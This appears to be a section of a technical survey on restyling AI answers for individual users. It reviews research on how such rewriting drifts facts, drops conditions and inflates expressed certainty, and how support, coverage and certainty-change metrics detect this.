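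The formula follows from a target that multiplies the large model's probability by the effect of the history on the small model. The small model's probability with the history appears in both the target and the draft, so it cancels, and the server can run the check without private data. The check therefore doesn't measure how much the profile changed a word's probability. It stops words that the small model would favour for any user but that are implausible under the large model. If the device model writes "real" because the user sells supplements, the server compares only the probabilities that the two models give "real" without the history, and the word may well be plausible under both.

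Lv and colleagues measured speed and overlap with the users' own texts. On writing product reviews, ROUGE-1 was 23.2 for a 0.6-billion-parameter device model with the history, 31.2 for a 32-billion-parameter server model without it, and 33.0 for SpecSteer. A looser check made the system 2.36 times as fast as the server model alone, with slightly lower overlap. These results don't measure preservation, and SpecSteer writes no neutral answer to preserve. The server also receives every drafted word, including "Gino's", and Lv and colleagues leave protecting those words to later additions.

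### Locking literal spans

Restyling should leave some parts of an answer unchanged, character for character. A program can guarantee this by denying the restyler access to those parts.

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) rewrites existing user messages to chatbots in the voices of invented people, to produce training data that covers more than one kind of user. The program masks quoted text, code, web addresses and numbers before each rewrite and restores them afterwards. If the rewrite has lost any of them, the model tries again. The program doesn't mask names, but a developer could add that with a small labelling model like the one Zhang and colleagues use to clean questions.

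The system has several other limits besides the locks. It does not rewrite messages that need an exact format, such as translations or code. If a rewrite is less than half as long as the original message, the system keeps the original. The prompt also allows at most two chat markers per message, such as a greeting, an emoji or a bit of slang. Doan and colleagues report that this cap reduced overdone style, but that applying a persona's quirks to only a quarter of messages made no consistent difference.

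The messages exist before the system assigns a persona, so the persona has not influenced the text that goes into the rewrite. But the model writes the assistant's replies from scratch with the persona in its prompt, which is one-pass personalization, so the locks have protected only the questions.

Doan and colleagues did measure preservation, comparing each rewrite with its source. An LLM judge found that 96.6% kept the user's intent and 67.1% took on the persona's style. Under a stricter label that also counted added content, dropped content and changes of scope, only about three in four messages kept exactly the same request, so the 96.6% figure misses most of the drift. Both preservation figures are for the whole pipeline, so the contribution of the locks is unknown. Keeping a request intact is also easier than keeping every claim in a medical answer.

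Masking also forces the restyler to choose words like "small" or "big" without access to the number they describe, because it receives only a placeholder.

### Writing the style down and banning new facts

A restyler can also receive a written description of the style instead of a profile it must interpret. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) built SP-Refine around a form with 28 fields, covering features such as sentence length, word choice, transitions, formality and formatting. A model reads four of the user's past texts and fills in each field with a pattern and quoted evidence. In most fields, it also lists habits to avoid. If the texts don't show a habit, the model has to say so. People can read and correct the completed form.

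SP-Refine then drafts the text and revises it twice, both times with an instruction not to alter or add facts. In the first revision, the model applies every relevant field, then scores its own result from 1 to 5 on five aspects of style. In the second, it works on the aspects that scored 1 or 2, then those that scored 3, and leaves the rest unchanged.

SP-Refine's draft is not neutral, because the model writes it from the user's past texts and is told to pick up their style. *TWICE* (Jin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a system that simulates a person's tweets, also nominally separates content from style, but its content stage already uses the person's profile and history. A developer could still apply SP-Refine's revision step to a neutral answer.

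Patel and colleagues compared the final texts with the first drafts on three writing tasks with three models. An LLM judge scored style and, separately, task quality, which includes factual accuracy and coverage. The revisions raised the style score in five of the nine settings. Task quality fell in eight of the nine, by 0.05 points or less on a five-point scale. So revising under an explicit ban on changing facts did not improve the content and may have damaged it slightly. These differences are too small to prove much, and the judge compared each text with what the user had actually written, not with the draft, so the scores don't directly measure drift. Patel and colleagues warn that the generated texts can contain invented quantitative claims, and they advise anyone deploying such a system to check for them.

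DeepSeek-V4-Flash's revisions also overlapped less with the users' real texts than its drafts did in eight of nine comparisons. Patel and colleagues suspect that the drafts were already close and the revisions replaced words that had been right. If so, editing only where needed would have worked better than applying every field.

Some of the fields would cause drift if a restyler followed them faithfully. They record how much the user hedges, how much certainty the user expresses, the order in which the user makes points, and how the user ends a text. These are fair descriptions of how somebody writes, but applying them to a medical answer would change the answer's confidence and emphasis, and a ban on new facts doesn't clearly forbid either change. It would be better to delete those fields before using the form in an assistant.

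### The vitamin D answer with locked spans

PersonaFactory locks quotations, code, web addresses and numbers. In the neutral answer about vitamin D, it would lock only the figure "6%", so all three planted changes would get through. "6% fewer colds" keeps that figure, the change involving "small but real" affects no locked text, and neither does moving the dose warning into brackets at the end.

Adding names to the list makes things slightly worse. "Vitamin D" occurs four times in the neutral answer and twice in the restyled one, so a strict program would reject the text, but it can't determine which omissions matter. One missing mention is harmless, because "very high doses" is clear without it. The other was lost when the restyled answer dropped the sentence saying that the trials do not establish an effect.

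Locking longer phrases would prevent more errors. If the program protected "6% lower odds of getting at least one respiratory infection", the restyler couldn't turn it into fewer colds, though it could still add a loose explanation after it. To stop the confidence drift, the program would also have to protect "the trials do not establish that vitamin D prevents infections". Those two phrases make up 20 of the neutral answer's 70 words and are its stiffest part, so a user who asked for casual prose would get the hardest part of the answer unchanged. The warning could still end up in brackets on the last line, because a lock fixes a phrase's wording but not its position.

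In principle, SP-Refine's ban on altered facts covers the false claim about colds. But a restyler that equates lower odds with fewer infections won't detect that it has broken the rule. And if the style description of a casual writer calls for few hedges, the restyler is following its instructions when it writes "small but real."

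## Changes to the facts and how they are measured

A developer who tells the restyler not to change the facts still has to compare the restyled answer with the neutral one to find out whether it changed them. Comparing the two claim by claim is the most informative method.

### Support and coverage

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, worked out such a comparison for hospital messages. They took 163 replies that doctors had written to prostate cancer patients, had language models rewrite them with more empathy, and checked each pair of texts in both directions. For a neutral answer *A* and a restyled answer *Y*, the method has three steps:

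1. A model splits *A* into claims and does the same with *Y*. It leaves out greetings, sympathy and anything else that makes no factual claim about the subject.
2. For each claim in *Y*, a model judges whether *A* entails it, which means that the claim has to be true if *A* is true. The fraction of claims that pass is the support.
3. For each claim in *A*, the model judges whether *Y* entails it. The fraction that pass is the coverage.

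support = (claims in Y that A entails) / (all claims in Y)

coverage = (claims in A that Y entails) / (all claims in A)

Luo and colleagues call support Fact-Precision and coverage Fact-Recall. Adding a claim during restyling lowers support, dropping one lowers coverage, and altering one usually lowers both.

The restyled vitamin D answer contains four claims, if the greeting doesn't count:

| Claim in the restyled answer | Does the neutral answer support it? |
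|---|---|
| In the trials, people who took vitamin D got 6% fewer colds | No, it gives 6% lower odds of getting at least one respiratory infection |
| The effect is small but real | No, it says the trials do not establish an effect |
| People who are low on vitamin D have other reasons to take it, such as bone health | Yes |
| Very high doses can do harm | Yes |

Support is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. Coverage is also 2/4, because the restyled answer contains the dose warning and the point about deficiency but not the correct trial result or the statement that the trials are inconclusive. Under a strict entailment test, both the confidence drift in "small but real" and the fact drift about colds are failures.

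The two fractions are equal here because the restyler replaced two claims with two wrong ones. If it had also added "especially if you take it every day", support would fall to 2/5 and coverage would stay at 2/4. If it had replied only that very high doses can do harm, support would be 1/1 but coverage would be 1/4. A developer who measures only support will therefore favour restylers that leave things out.

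Restyled claims can be true even when support is low. The trials of daily doses had a better result than the rest, so the added phrase has some basis. It still fails because the neutral answer doesn't contain it, and a restyler that adds things from its own memory loses the main advantage of writing a neutral answer first.

The fractions depend on how the model splits the text into claims. "The effect is small but real" could be one claim or two, that there is an effect and that it is small. With two claims, support is 2/5 if the judge rejects both and 3/5 if it accepts only "small". That is a large difference to come from splitting and judging alone, so figures are comparable only when the same splitter and judge produced them.

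There are also two ways to combine scores across answers. Suppose one answer has 1 of 2 claims supported and another has 18 of 18. Averaging the two scores gives 0.75, but pooling the claims gives 19/20, or 0.95. Luo and colleagues report both, and the figures below are pooled unless the text says otherwise.

### Why similarity scores mislead

Splitting and judging claims takes many model calls, so developers often compute a similarity score instead. Some use a word-overlap score such as ROUGE-1. Others use BERTScore, which matches every word in one text with the closest word in the other by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word in its context). Neither score measures whether the claims in one text follow from the other.

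ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, can be higher for a sentence that reverses a claim than for a faithful rewrite. Changing "may" to "won't" in "In people with a deficiency, vitamin D may reduce bone loss" reverses the meaning but keeps ten of the eleven words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.91. A faithful casual version, "If you're low on it, vitamin D might slow the thinning of your bones", shares only the words "vitamin" and "D" with the original and scores 0.16. The casual version would do better on an embedding score, because "thinning of your bones" is close in meaning to "bone loss". But the reversed sentence would also score high, since nearly every word has an almost identical counterpart in the original.

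This problem is worse for restyling than for most writing tasks, because a good restyler changes the words on purpose, which lowers the word overlap.

Movidi and Russell (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, encountered a related problem when testing AIVisor, an assistant that answers students' questions about their degrees. They compared ten configurations, some of which used the student's academic record, on twelve questions. Each question had one generic reference answer that a faculty adviser had verified. With personalization, the average BERTScore fell from 0.848 to 0.841. They attribute the drop to the metric, arguing that an answer fitted to one student must differ from a generic reference. An informal review of the answers suggested no increase in hallucination (invented content), and a separate score for how well the retrieved documents supported the answers rose from 0.655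 to 0.711.

Their explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The review was informal, there were only twelve questions, and AIVisor answers in one pass. The fall in BERTScore is tiny, and their confidence interval for it, −0.017 to +0.020, includes zero even though they report the fall as highly significant.

The scores disagreed about the same answers. METEOR, which counts shared words but also accepts synonyms and different endings, rose from 0.251 to 0.361, and two plain word-overlap scores rose slightly. A developer using only BERTScore would have concluded that personalization made the answers slightly worse, and one using only METEOR that it made them much better, but neither would have learned whether a fact had changed.

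### Doctors' replies rewritten with more empathy

Luo and colleagues' experiment is close to a restyling pass. A model takes a text that already has the right content and changes its tone for the patient who asked. The model receives the question but no stored profile.

The doctors' 163 replies contained 934 medical claims. Given a simple instruction to add empathy and keep the meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92% of these claims, and 91% of the claims in its rewrites were supported by the doctors' replies. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B kept only 78 to 80%, and 21 to 25% of the claims in their rewrites had no basis in the doctors' replies. Every model's rewrites contained 28 to 53% more claims than the doctors' replies.

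Gemini's lead is probably real, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also split the answers into claims and judged them, so it graded its own rewrites. The human check covered only Llama's rewrites. Two machine-learning researchers reviewed the claims the program had flagged in them and agreed with 139 of 191 omissions and 219 of 262 additions. Many of the others were paraphrases that the program had judged too strictly. Correcting these errors raises Llama's coverage from 0.80 to 0.85 and its support from 0.79 to 0.82. The corrected scores are upper limits because the researchers checked only flagged claims and could not find changes the program had missed.

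Claim counts also don't show which changes matter. Two urologists read Llama's rewrites without seeing the program's results and flagged 32 of the 163 for possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. In 13, the model recommended a follow-up that the doctor hadn't suggested, which can cause needless appointments and worry. Another 11 contained speculation or factual errors, 4 gave false reassurance or caused unnecessary fear, and 4 added advice nobody asked for. In one rewrite, the model added that a seat with more cushioning could help.

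The program caught a matching change in 29 of those 32 replies, so it rarely missed what the urologists cared about. But it also flagged many additions that they did not object to. A support score of 0.79 therefore sounds more alarming than the urologists' finding that about one reply in five had a significant problem, though that rate is still far too high for a hospital.

The additions grew as the researchers told Gemini to be empathic, then highly empathic, then extremely empathic. Coverage stayed about the same, but support fell from 0.91 to 0.80 to 0.78, and the average number of claims rose from 1.45 to 2.24 to 2.41 times the original. Gemini apparently ran out of caring phrases when it was asked to sound very caring, and started adding advice.

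Short replies are also risky. With the weaker models, support was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for short replies than for long ones (0.65 against 0.88 for Mistral). Luo and colleagues think that models treat a brief answer as incomplete and fill it in. For a two-pass system, this suggests writing a neutral answer detailed enough that the restyler has little to add, and not restyling very short answers.

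A stricter prompt seemed to help. After an expert reviewed the first rewrites, the researchers added explicit limits on what the model could change, and Gemini's coverage rose from 0.95 to 0.99 and its support from 0.89 to 0.93. But the comparison covered only the 14 questions that a model could answer without the patient's records. If those replies were typical, they contained about 80 claims, so the gain in coverage is about three claims.

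### Rewriting for a lay reader

Users are more likely to need simpler language than more empathy. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) describes a version of Llama 3 trained to write medical text at a set school grade, and compares it with GPT-4 at grades 5, 8 and 11. Two medical experts rated the texts with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.807, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At grade 5, the Llama model scored up to 0.8 points higher than GPT-4 for accuracy and fluency. At grades 8 and 11, it was level or slightly ahead.

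*MedReadCtrl* concludes that controlling the reading level does not compromise the content. The ratings show that a model trained for simple language can be at least as accurate as a general model that writes at the same level. They don't show how simplification itself affects accuracy, because both models were simplifying. To measure that, the experts would have to compare each simplified text with its source, claim by claim. The general model was GPT-4, which is several generations old, and a current one might well do as well as the trained model.

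### PERPL: explanations rewritten for simulated readers

Neither medical study gave the rewriting model a stored profile, but PERPL uses one. Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built PERPL in *Same Verdict, Different Readers* to rewrite fact-checks, which are short explanations of why a public claim is true or false. The rewriter receives the claim, the verdict, the evidence, an existing explanation and a reader profile. The profile gives the reader's age, gender, education, news habits and interests, and how much they prefer deliberation, trust intuition and consider opposing evidence.

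Real readers' ideal explanations don't exist in any dataset, so Wen and colleagues trained the rewriter on the choices of simulated readers:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, writes four explanations for each fact-check. One is direct, one is organised around the evidence, one around the reasoning, and one is in plain language.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, audits them for fidelity and style. GPT-5.6 Sol gets up to two rounds of revision, and the fact-check leaves the dataset unless all four explanations pass.
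3. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, plays a reader with a given profile and picks a favourite. It does this four times with the explanations in different positions, and the choice counts only if the same explanation wins at least three times and then beats the original explanation in both orders.
4. The researchers look for two readers of the same fact-check who prefer opposite explanations. These pairs help to separate personal taste from general quality, because each text is the winner for one reader and the loser for the other.
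5. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, learns to write the chosen explanations. It then trains on the opposite pairs, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. This is Stage I.
6. In Stage II, the small model writes four new explanations for each reader. The auditor removes unfaithful ones, the simulated reader compares the rest in pairs, and the small model trains again on the results.

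Stage II ranks the explanations by Borda score, which is the average result of an explanation's comparisons, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An explanation that beats three rivals in both orders, and wins one comparison and loses one against a fourth, scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. Up to two high scorers per reader become positive examples.

The simulated readers are not very consistent. In a test on 30 fact-checks, only 58.9% of their single choices stayed the same when the explanations were reordered. Requiring three wins out of four raised this to 71.0%, so the training data still contain a lot of noise.

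The main test used 271 new fact-checks with ten profiles each, or 2,710 pairs. Three LLM judges (Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash) voted on whether each rewrite was faithful to the evidence. Each judge then took the reader's role and compared the rewrite with the original explanation in both orders. The other models in the table received the same inputs and instructions but no training for the task. The last column gives the share of rewrites that passed the fidelity vote and beat the original in both orders, averaged over the judges.

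| Rewriter | Passed the fidelity vote | Passed and preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.7% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.2% | 61.3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 92.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 75.3% |
| PERPL (trained Qwen3.5-4B) | 95.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.1% |

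Out of 2,710 rewrites, the untrained 4B model failed on about 704, Claude Sonnet 5 on about 456, PERPL on 115 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 25. Faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the choice of restyler, but not on size alone, since training made the smallest model in the table more faithful than most of the larger ones.

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to fidelity. Two of the three judges preferred Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites to the originals more often than they preferred GPT-6 Astra's, although Sonnet 5 failed the fidelity vote about 18 times as often. A company that tested restylers only by asking users which answer they liked could easily pick the less faithful one.

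PERPL's rewrites seem to be personal. In direct comparisons, a rewrite for the intended reader beat PERPL's rewrite for a randomly chosen other reader 74.7% of the time, and its rewrite for the most different reader 83.4% of the time. These figures leave out ties and comparisons where the order changed the result. PERPL's rewrites also beat GPT-6 Astra's 64.1% of the time. A simulated reader made all these choices, so they show that PERPL fits its rewrites to the simulation, and nobody has yet tested it on real readers.

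#### What happened to fidelity during training

Wen and colleagues also tested versions of PERPL with parts of the training removed. GPT-5.6 Luna alone judged fidelity in this test. It was stricter than the majority vote, so the full system scores 93.3% here instead of 95.8%.

| Version | Faithful | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen explanations only | 94.9% | 81.3% |
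| Stage I, which adds the opposite pairs | 95.4% | 82.7% |
| Full PERPL, which adds Stage II | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| Full PERPL with one positive example per reader | 88.3% | 91.4% |
| Full PERPL without the extra term that raises the probability of preferred texts | 88.8% | 85.0% |
| Full PERPL without the Borda ranking | 87.8% | 90.4% |
| Full PERPL without the filter on positive examples | 86.4% | 86.8% |

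Most of the fidelity came from the first step, fine-tuning on explanations that had passed an audit. This gave 94.9%, compared with 74.0% for the untrained model under the more lenient vote, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a small restyler. Hao and colleagues trained their restyler, RPO, on users' own texts without a comparable audit of the training examples.

Fidelity then fell when the rewriter trained further on what readers liked. From Stage I to the full system, unfaithful rewrites rose from about 126 to 181 out of 2,710, while the share of rewrites that readers preferred rose by seven percentage points. Fidelity fell much further in the weaker versions of Stage II, to between 86% and 89%. The version with one positive example per reader was the most popular and one of the less faithful. The version without the filter on positive examples was worse than the full system on both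 measures, so fidelity and popularity don't simply trade off.

Fidelity fell even though the auditor had removed unfaithful texts before the reader chose, probably because the removed texts leave the training data. The rewriter learns from the texts that readers rejected but not from those that failed the audit, so nothing in Stage II trains it to avoid unfaithful writing. Using the failed texts as rejected examples would be an obvious change to try, but Wen and colleagues don't report trying it. Another remedy, which doesn't depend on training, is to run the audit again on every finished answer.

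#### How far the results carry over

PERPL's pass rates are not drift rates, for several reasons. First, its rewriter receives the evidence, so the audit accepts a fact added from the evidence even if the original explanation lacked it. In a two-pass assistant, the restyler usually has only the neutral answer, so an added fact would come from the model's memory.

The audit also measures something close to support and hardly measures coverage. The auditor's instructions allow different explanations to rely on different parts of the evidence, as long as each has enough. One published example refutes the claim that plants and oceans can absorb all our carbon dioxide. A reader who likes to deliberate gets two paragraphs, including the caveat that the material doesn't quantify how much the natural sinks can absorb. A reader who relies on intuition gets the verdict and one sentence of explanation.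 Both versions are faithful to the evidence, but the short one omits most of the long one's claims.

A pass rate for whole texts can't be compared with a fraction of claims. Gemini's rewrites of the doctors' replies had a support of 0.91. If a rewrite has seven claims and each is independently supported with probability 0.91, the chance that all seven are supported is 0.91⁷, or about 52%. The auditor in PERPL looks for material defects and would pass some rewrites with a minor one, so the two measures also differ in strictness.

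The choice of fact-checks probably makes the results look better than they would in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues kept only fact-checks that had a clear verdict, supported or refuted, and for which all four styles had passed the audit. This removes the fact-checks that are hard to explain faithfully from both the training and test sets. The vitamin D question would have been excluded because the trials don't settle it.

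Unlike some real profiles, these also contain no opinions about the claim or reasons to want a particular verdict, and the simulated reader is instructed not to assume any belief about it. PERPL therefore tests whether a rewriter stays faithful while adapting to someone's education and habits of thought, but not whether it does so when the reader has a stake in the verdict, for example because they sell supplements.

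### Conditions that disappear

The best evidence on how often models drop the conditions of a claim comes from summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways of making a conclusion broader:

- The summary turns a result about a specific group into a generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
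- It changes the past tense into the present, so that a finding about the people in the study becomes a finding about people now.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who might also be taking metformin or insulin. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the claim about safety.

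The summaries of short abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts did. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one, compared with 89 of the summaries Llama 3.3 70B wrote. Peters and Chin-Yee describe such differences by saying, for instance, that the summaries were "39 times" more likely to overgeneralise. But 39 is a ratio of odds, and the raw counts differ by a factor of about 4.5. This is the same confusion of odds and risk as in "6% fewer colds", which suggests that people make this mistake as well as restylers.

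People can summarise research without broadening its conclusions. Expert summaries of the same medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from the articles in how broad their conclusions were. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But the experts were writing for other doctors, and someone writing for a lay audience might have cut more.

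Telling the models to be accurate mostly made their summaries worse. The table gives the share of the 100 medical abstracts for which the summary added a broad conclusion that was not in the abstract.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

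Peters and Chin-Yee's result seems to contradict that of Luo and colleagues, whose stricter prompt improved both support and coverage, but the prompts were different. Peters and Chin-Yee's asked only for no inaccuracies, which wouldn't stop a model that equates "was better than placebo" with "is effective" from replacing one with the other. Luo and colleagues wrote their limits after an expert had found specific mistakes. A restyler prompt that tells the model to keep the dose, the group, the duration and the comparison is therefore more promising than one that asks for accuracy. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, also matters. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

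These results should be discounted somewhat when applied to restyling, because summarizing requires leaving things out, unlike restyling, and because all the models date from March 2025 or earlier. A broad conclusion also isn't necessarily wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified each one. Their three categories would probably flag "the effect is small but real", which is in the present tense, and miss "got 6% fewer colds", which is in the past tense and about the trials, so restyled answers still need to be checked claim by claim.

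Those checks can also lose the conditions on a claim. If the splitter treats the condition in "In people with a deficiency, vitamin D may reduce bone loss" as background and keeps only "vitamin D may reduce bone loss", a restyler that drops the condition too will still get a full coverage score. The splitter has to keep every condition attached to its claim. A developer can test this with little effort by deliberately deleting conditions from neutral answers and counting how many deletions the check catches.

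A restyler can also broaden a claim when the neutral answer never stated its conditions. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generic statements differently. The models may read a generic sentence as covering more than its author meant, which would help explain why their summaries are too broad. A restyler could broaden a generic sentence in the neutral answer in the same way, and a judge built on a similar model might miss the change. Stating the group and the setting in the neutral answer avoids the ambiguity.

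### Rewriting a rewrite

A conversation rarely ends with one restyled answer. The user may ask for a shorter version, then a simpler one, and if each is a rewrite of the previous text, small losses add up. If every rewrite kept 92% of the claims, as Gemini's rewrites of the doctors' replies did, and the losses were independent, three rewrites in a row would keep 78%. At 80% per rewrite, they would keep 51%.

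Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested much longer chains. Most of their experiments translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one example, which used Thai, the news item was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the item said that the accident had caused damage of up to £50,000, and after ten, it said that a bus had been fined.

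In a smaller experiment that is closer to restyling, models rephrased 30 news texts over 100 successive rounds, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The researchers scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each one against a reference, here the original news item. The share of correct claims fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round. Llama 3.1 8B lost the least, and chains that mixed Llama with Mistral and Gemma lost the most. FActScore checks only the claims still in the text, so omitted claims would not have lowered the score.

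The size of the loss is a poor guide to current assistants, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters and no user asks for a hundred rewrites. The settings that slowed the loss in the translation chains probably apply more widely. At a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, and more restrictive prompts preserved more of the facts. Because accuracy levelled off, multiplying 92% by itself overstates the loss for a careful restyler.

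A two-pass system can avoid the chain altogether, because it still has the neutral answer. When the user asks for a simpler version, the restyler should start again from that text with the new request added to the profile:

Y₂ = g(A, P₂), and not Y₂ = g(Y₁, P₂)

Each version is then one rewrite away from the neutral answer, however many versions the user asks for. The first formula also keeps the check simple, because support and coverage for every version use the same list of neutral claims. However, the new version may lose a phrase or example that the user liked in the previous one. The developer can give the restyler *Y₁* as a style guide, but that puts any mistake in *Y₁* back in the prompt.

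## Changes to the expressed confidence

A restyled answer can keep every claim in the neutral answer, with the right numbers and conditions, and still mislead the reader about how much to trust them. For example, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" and "tiny pleural effusions are present" describe the same finding on a chest X-ray, a little fluid around the lungs. A doctor might order another scan after reading the first version but start looking for the cause after reading the second.

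Expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds about a claim. It differs from accuracy, which is whether the claim is true, and from calibration, which is whether a source's confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated source calls 70% likely turn out to be true. Suppose a model writes "probably" in front of ten claims and seven of them are true. If a restyler deletes every "probably", seven of the claims are still true, but a reader who trusts the text will now be sure of three false ones. Checking the restyled answer against the facts won't reliably catch this, because a firmer version of a true claim is usually still true. Catching it requires comparing the restyled answer with the neutral one.

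A restyled answer that keeps the neutral answer's certainty can still be miscalibrated, because the neutral answer may already be too firm. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put risks into words, reviews earlier work which found that models tend to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty, and that their stated confidence in their own explanations averaged 94% regardless of the explanations' quality.

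### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text they are only supposed to reword. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite is firmer than the source. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, and it splits into an upward part and a downward part. If 30 of 100 rewrites are firmer than their sources and 15 are weaker, the distortion rate is 45%, with 30% upward and 15% downward.

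The difficulty is estimating *c*. Belem and colleagues first tried existing classifiers, small models that are trained on human ratings of certainty and score one text at a time. These detected added hedges but mostly missed added firmness, because they already gave many ordinary sentences nearly the top score. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" in one sentence raised its score only from 0.997 to 0.999. A language model that scored texts separately had the same problem.

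They therefore estimated δ directly, by having an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts:

1. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
2. It reasons about the wording of each text, then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B", for which text presents its main finding more confidently.
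3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If both runs favour the same text but to different degrees, the weaker rating counts. If they favour opposite texts, the pair counts as unchanged.

The distortion rate includes every difference the judge detects, however slight, so it measures how common the changes are and not how large.

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare texts of the same kind, 240 pairs in all. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' average rating, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others, so the judge is a better stand-in for the group than one person picked at random. But the annotators agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),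 so their average is an imprecise standard.

The judge also raises false alarms. In an earlier test with a simpler prompt, Belem and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences edited so that the difference in certainty was known. It recognised 99 of 100 sentences made less certain and 91 of 100 made more certain. But in 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it found nine increases and four decreases. Some of these may have been real differences, because three of the researchers struggled to agree on such pairs. Even so, distortion rates near 13% could consist mostly of false alarms.

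### How often rewriting changes certainty

The main test used two sets of single sentences. One contained 397 findings from scientific papers, which the models either paraphrased or rewrote as a *New York Times* journalist would. The other contained 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which the models either paraphrased or simplified for patients. Half of these 800 were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The table gives the distortion rates.

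| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Of these tasks, simplifying for patients is the closest to what an assistant's restyler does, and it had the lowest rate for most models. Belem and colleagues suggest that the subject matter explains the difference. Training data contains many general scientific claims, so models may fall back on familiar wording for them, whereas an X-ray sentence describes one patient about whom the model has no other information.

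The prompts may also explain part of the gap. The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences required the model to preserve all the clinical information and add no interpretation. The prompt for paraphrasing science required it to avoid copying phrases from the source, which almost forces it to replace the verbs and hedges that express certainty. A restyler prompt that requires new wording would probably cause the same problem.

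Most of the changes were slight. The judge rated 44–75% of the news rewrites as more or less certain than the source, but only 4–16% as "clearly" so. Among these clear changes, four of the five models increased certainty more often than they decreased it. One of the older classifiers also gave lower rates (29–42% for the news rewrites and 3–6% for the simplified X-ray sentences), but it ranked the kinds of task in the same order. "Up to 75%" is therefore the share of texts with some detectable change, and a user might not notice most of these changes.

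People also change the expressed certainty of findings when they write about them. When Belem and colleagues ran their judge on journalists' news texts about the same findings, the distortion rate was 23.9%. The comparison is only rough because the journalists had other information and other aims, but it suggests that the models did more than imitate the average news article.

#### Which way the certainty moved

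Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science (a raised-to-lowered ratio of 0.9), but on X-ray sentences it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty equally often on science (1.0), but lowered it more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences (0.6).

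A hedged sentence has more room to become firmer than to become weaker, so some increase in certainty is expected. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source texts by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On science, all the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain texts, but models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about a fifth of the texts that were already firm. In one example, a model changed a sentence saying that the researchers "show" an effect of a single meal to say that their analysis "proves" it.

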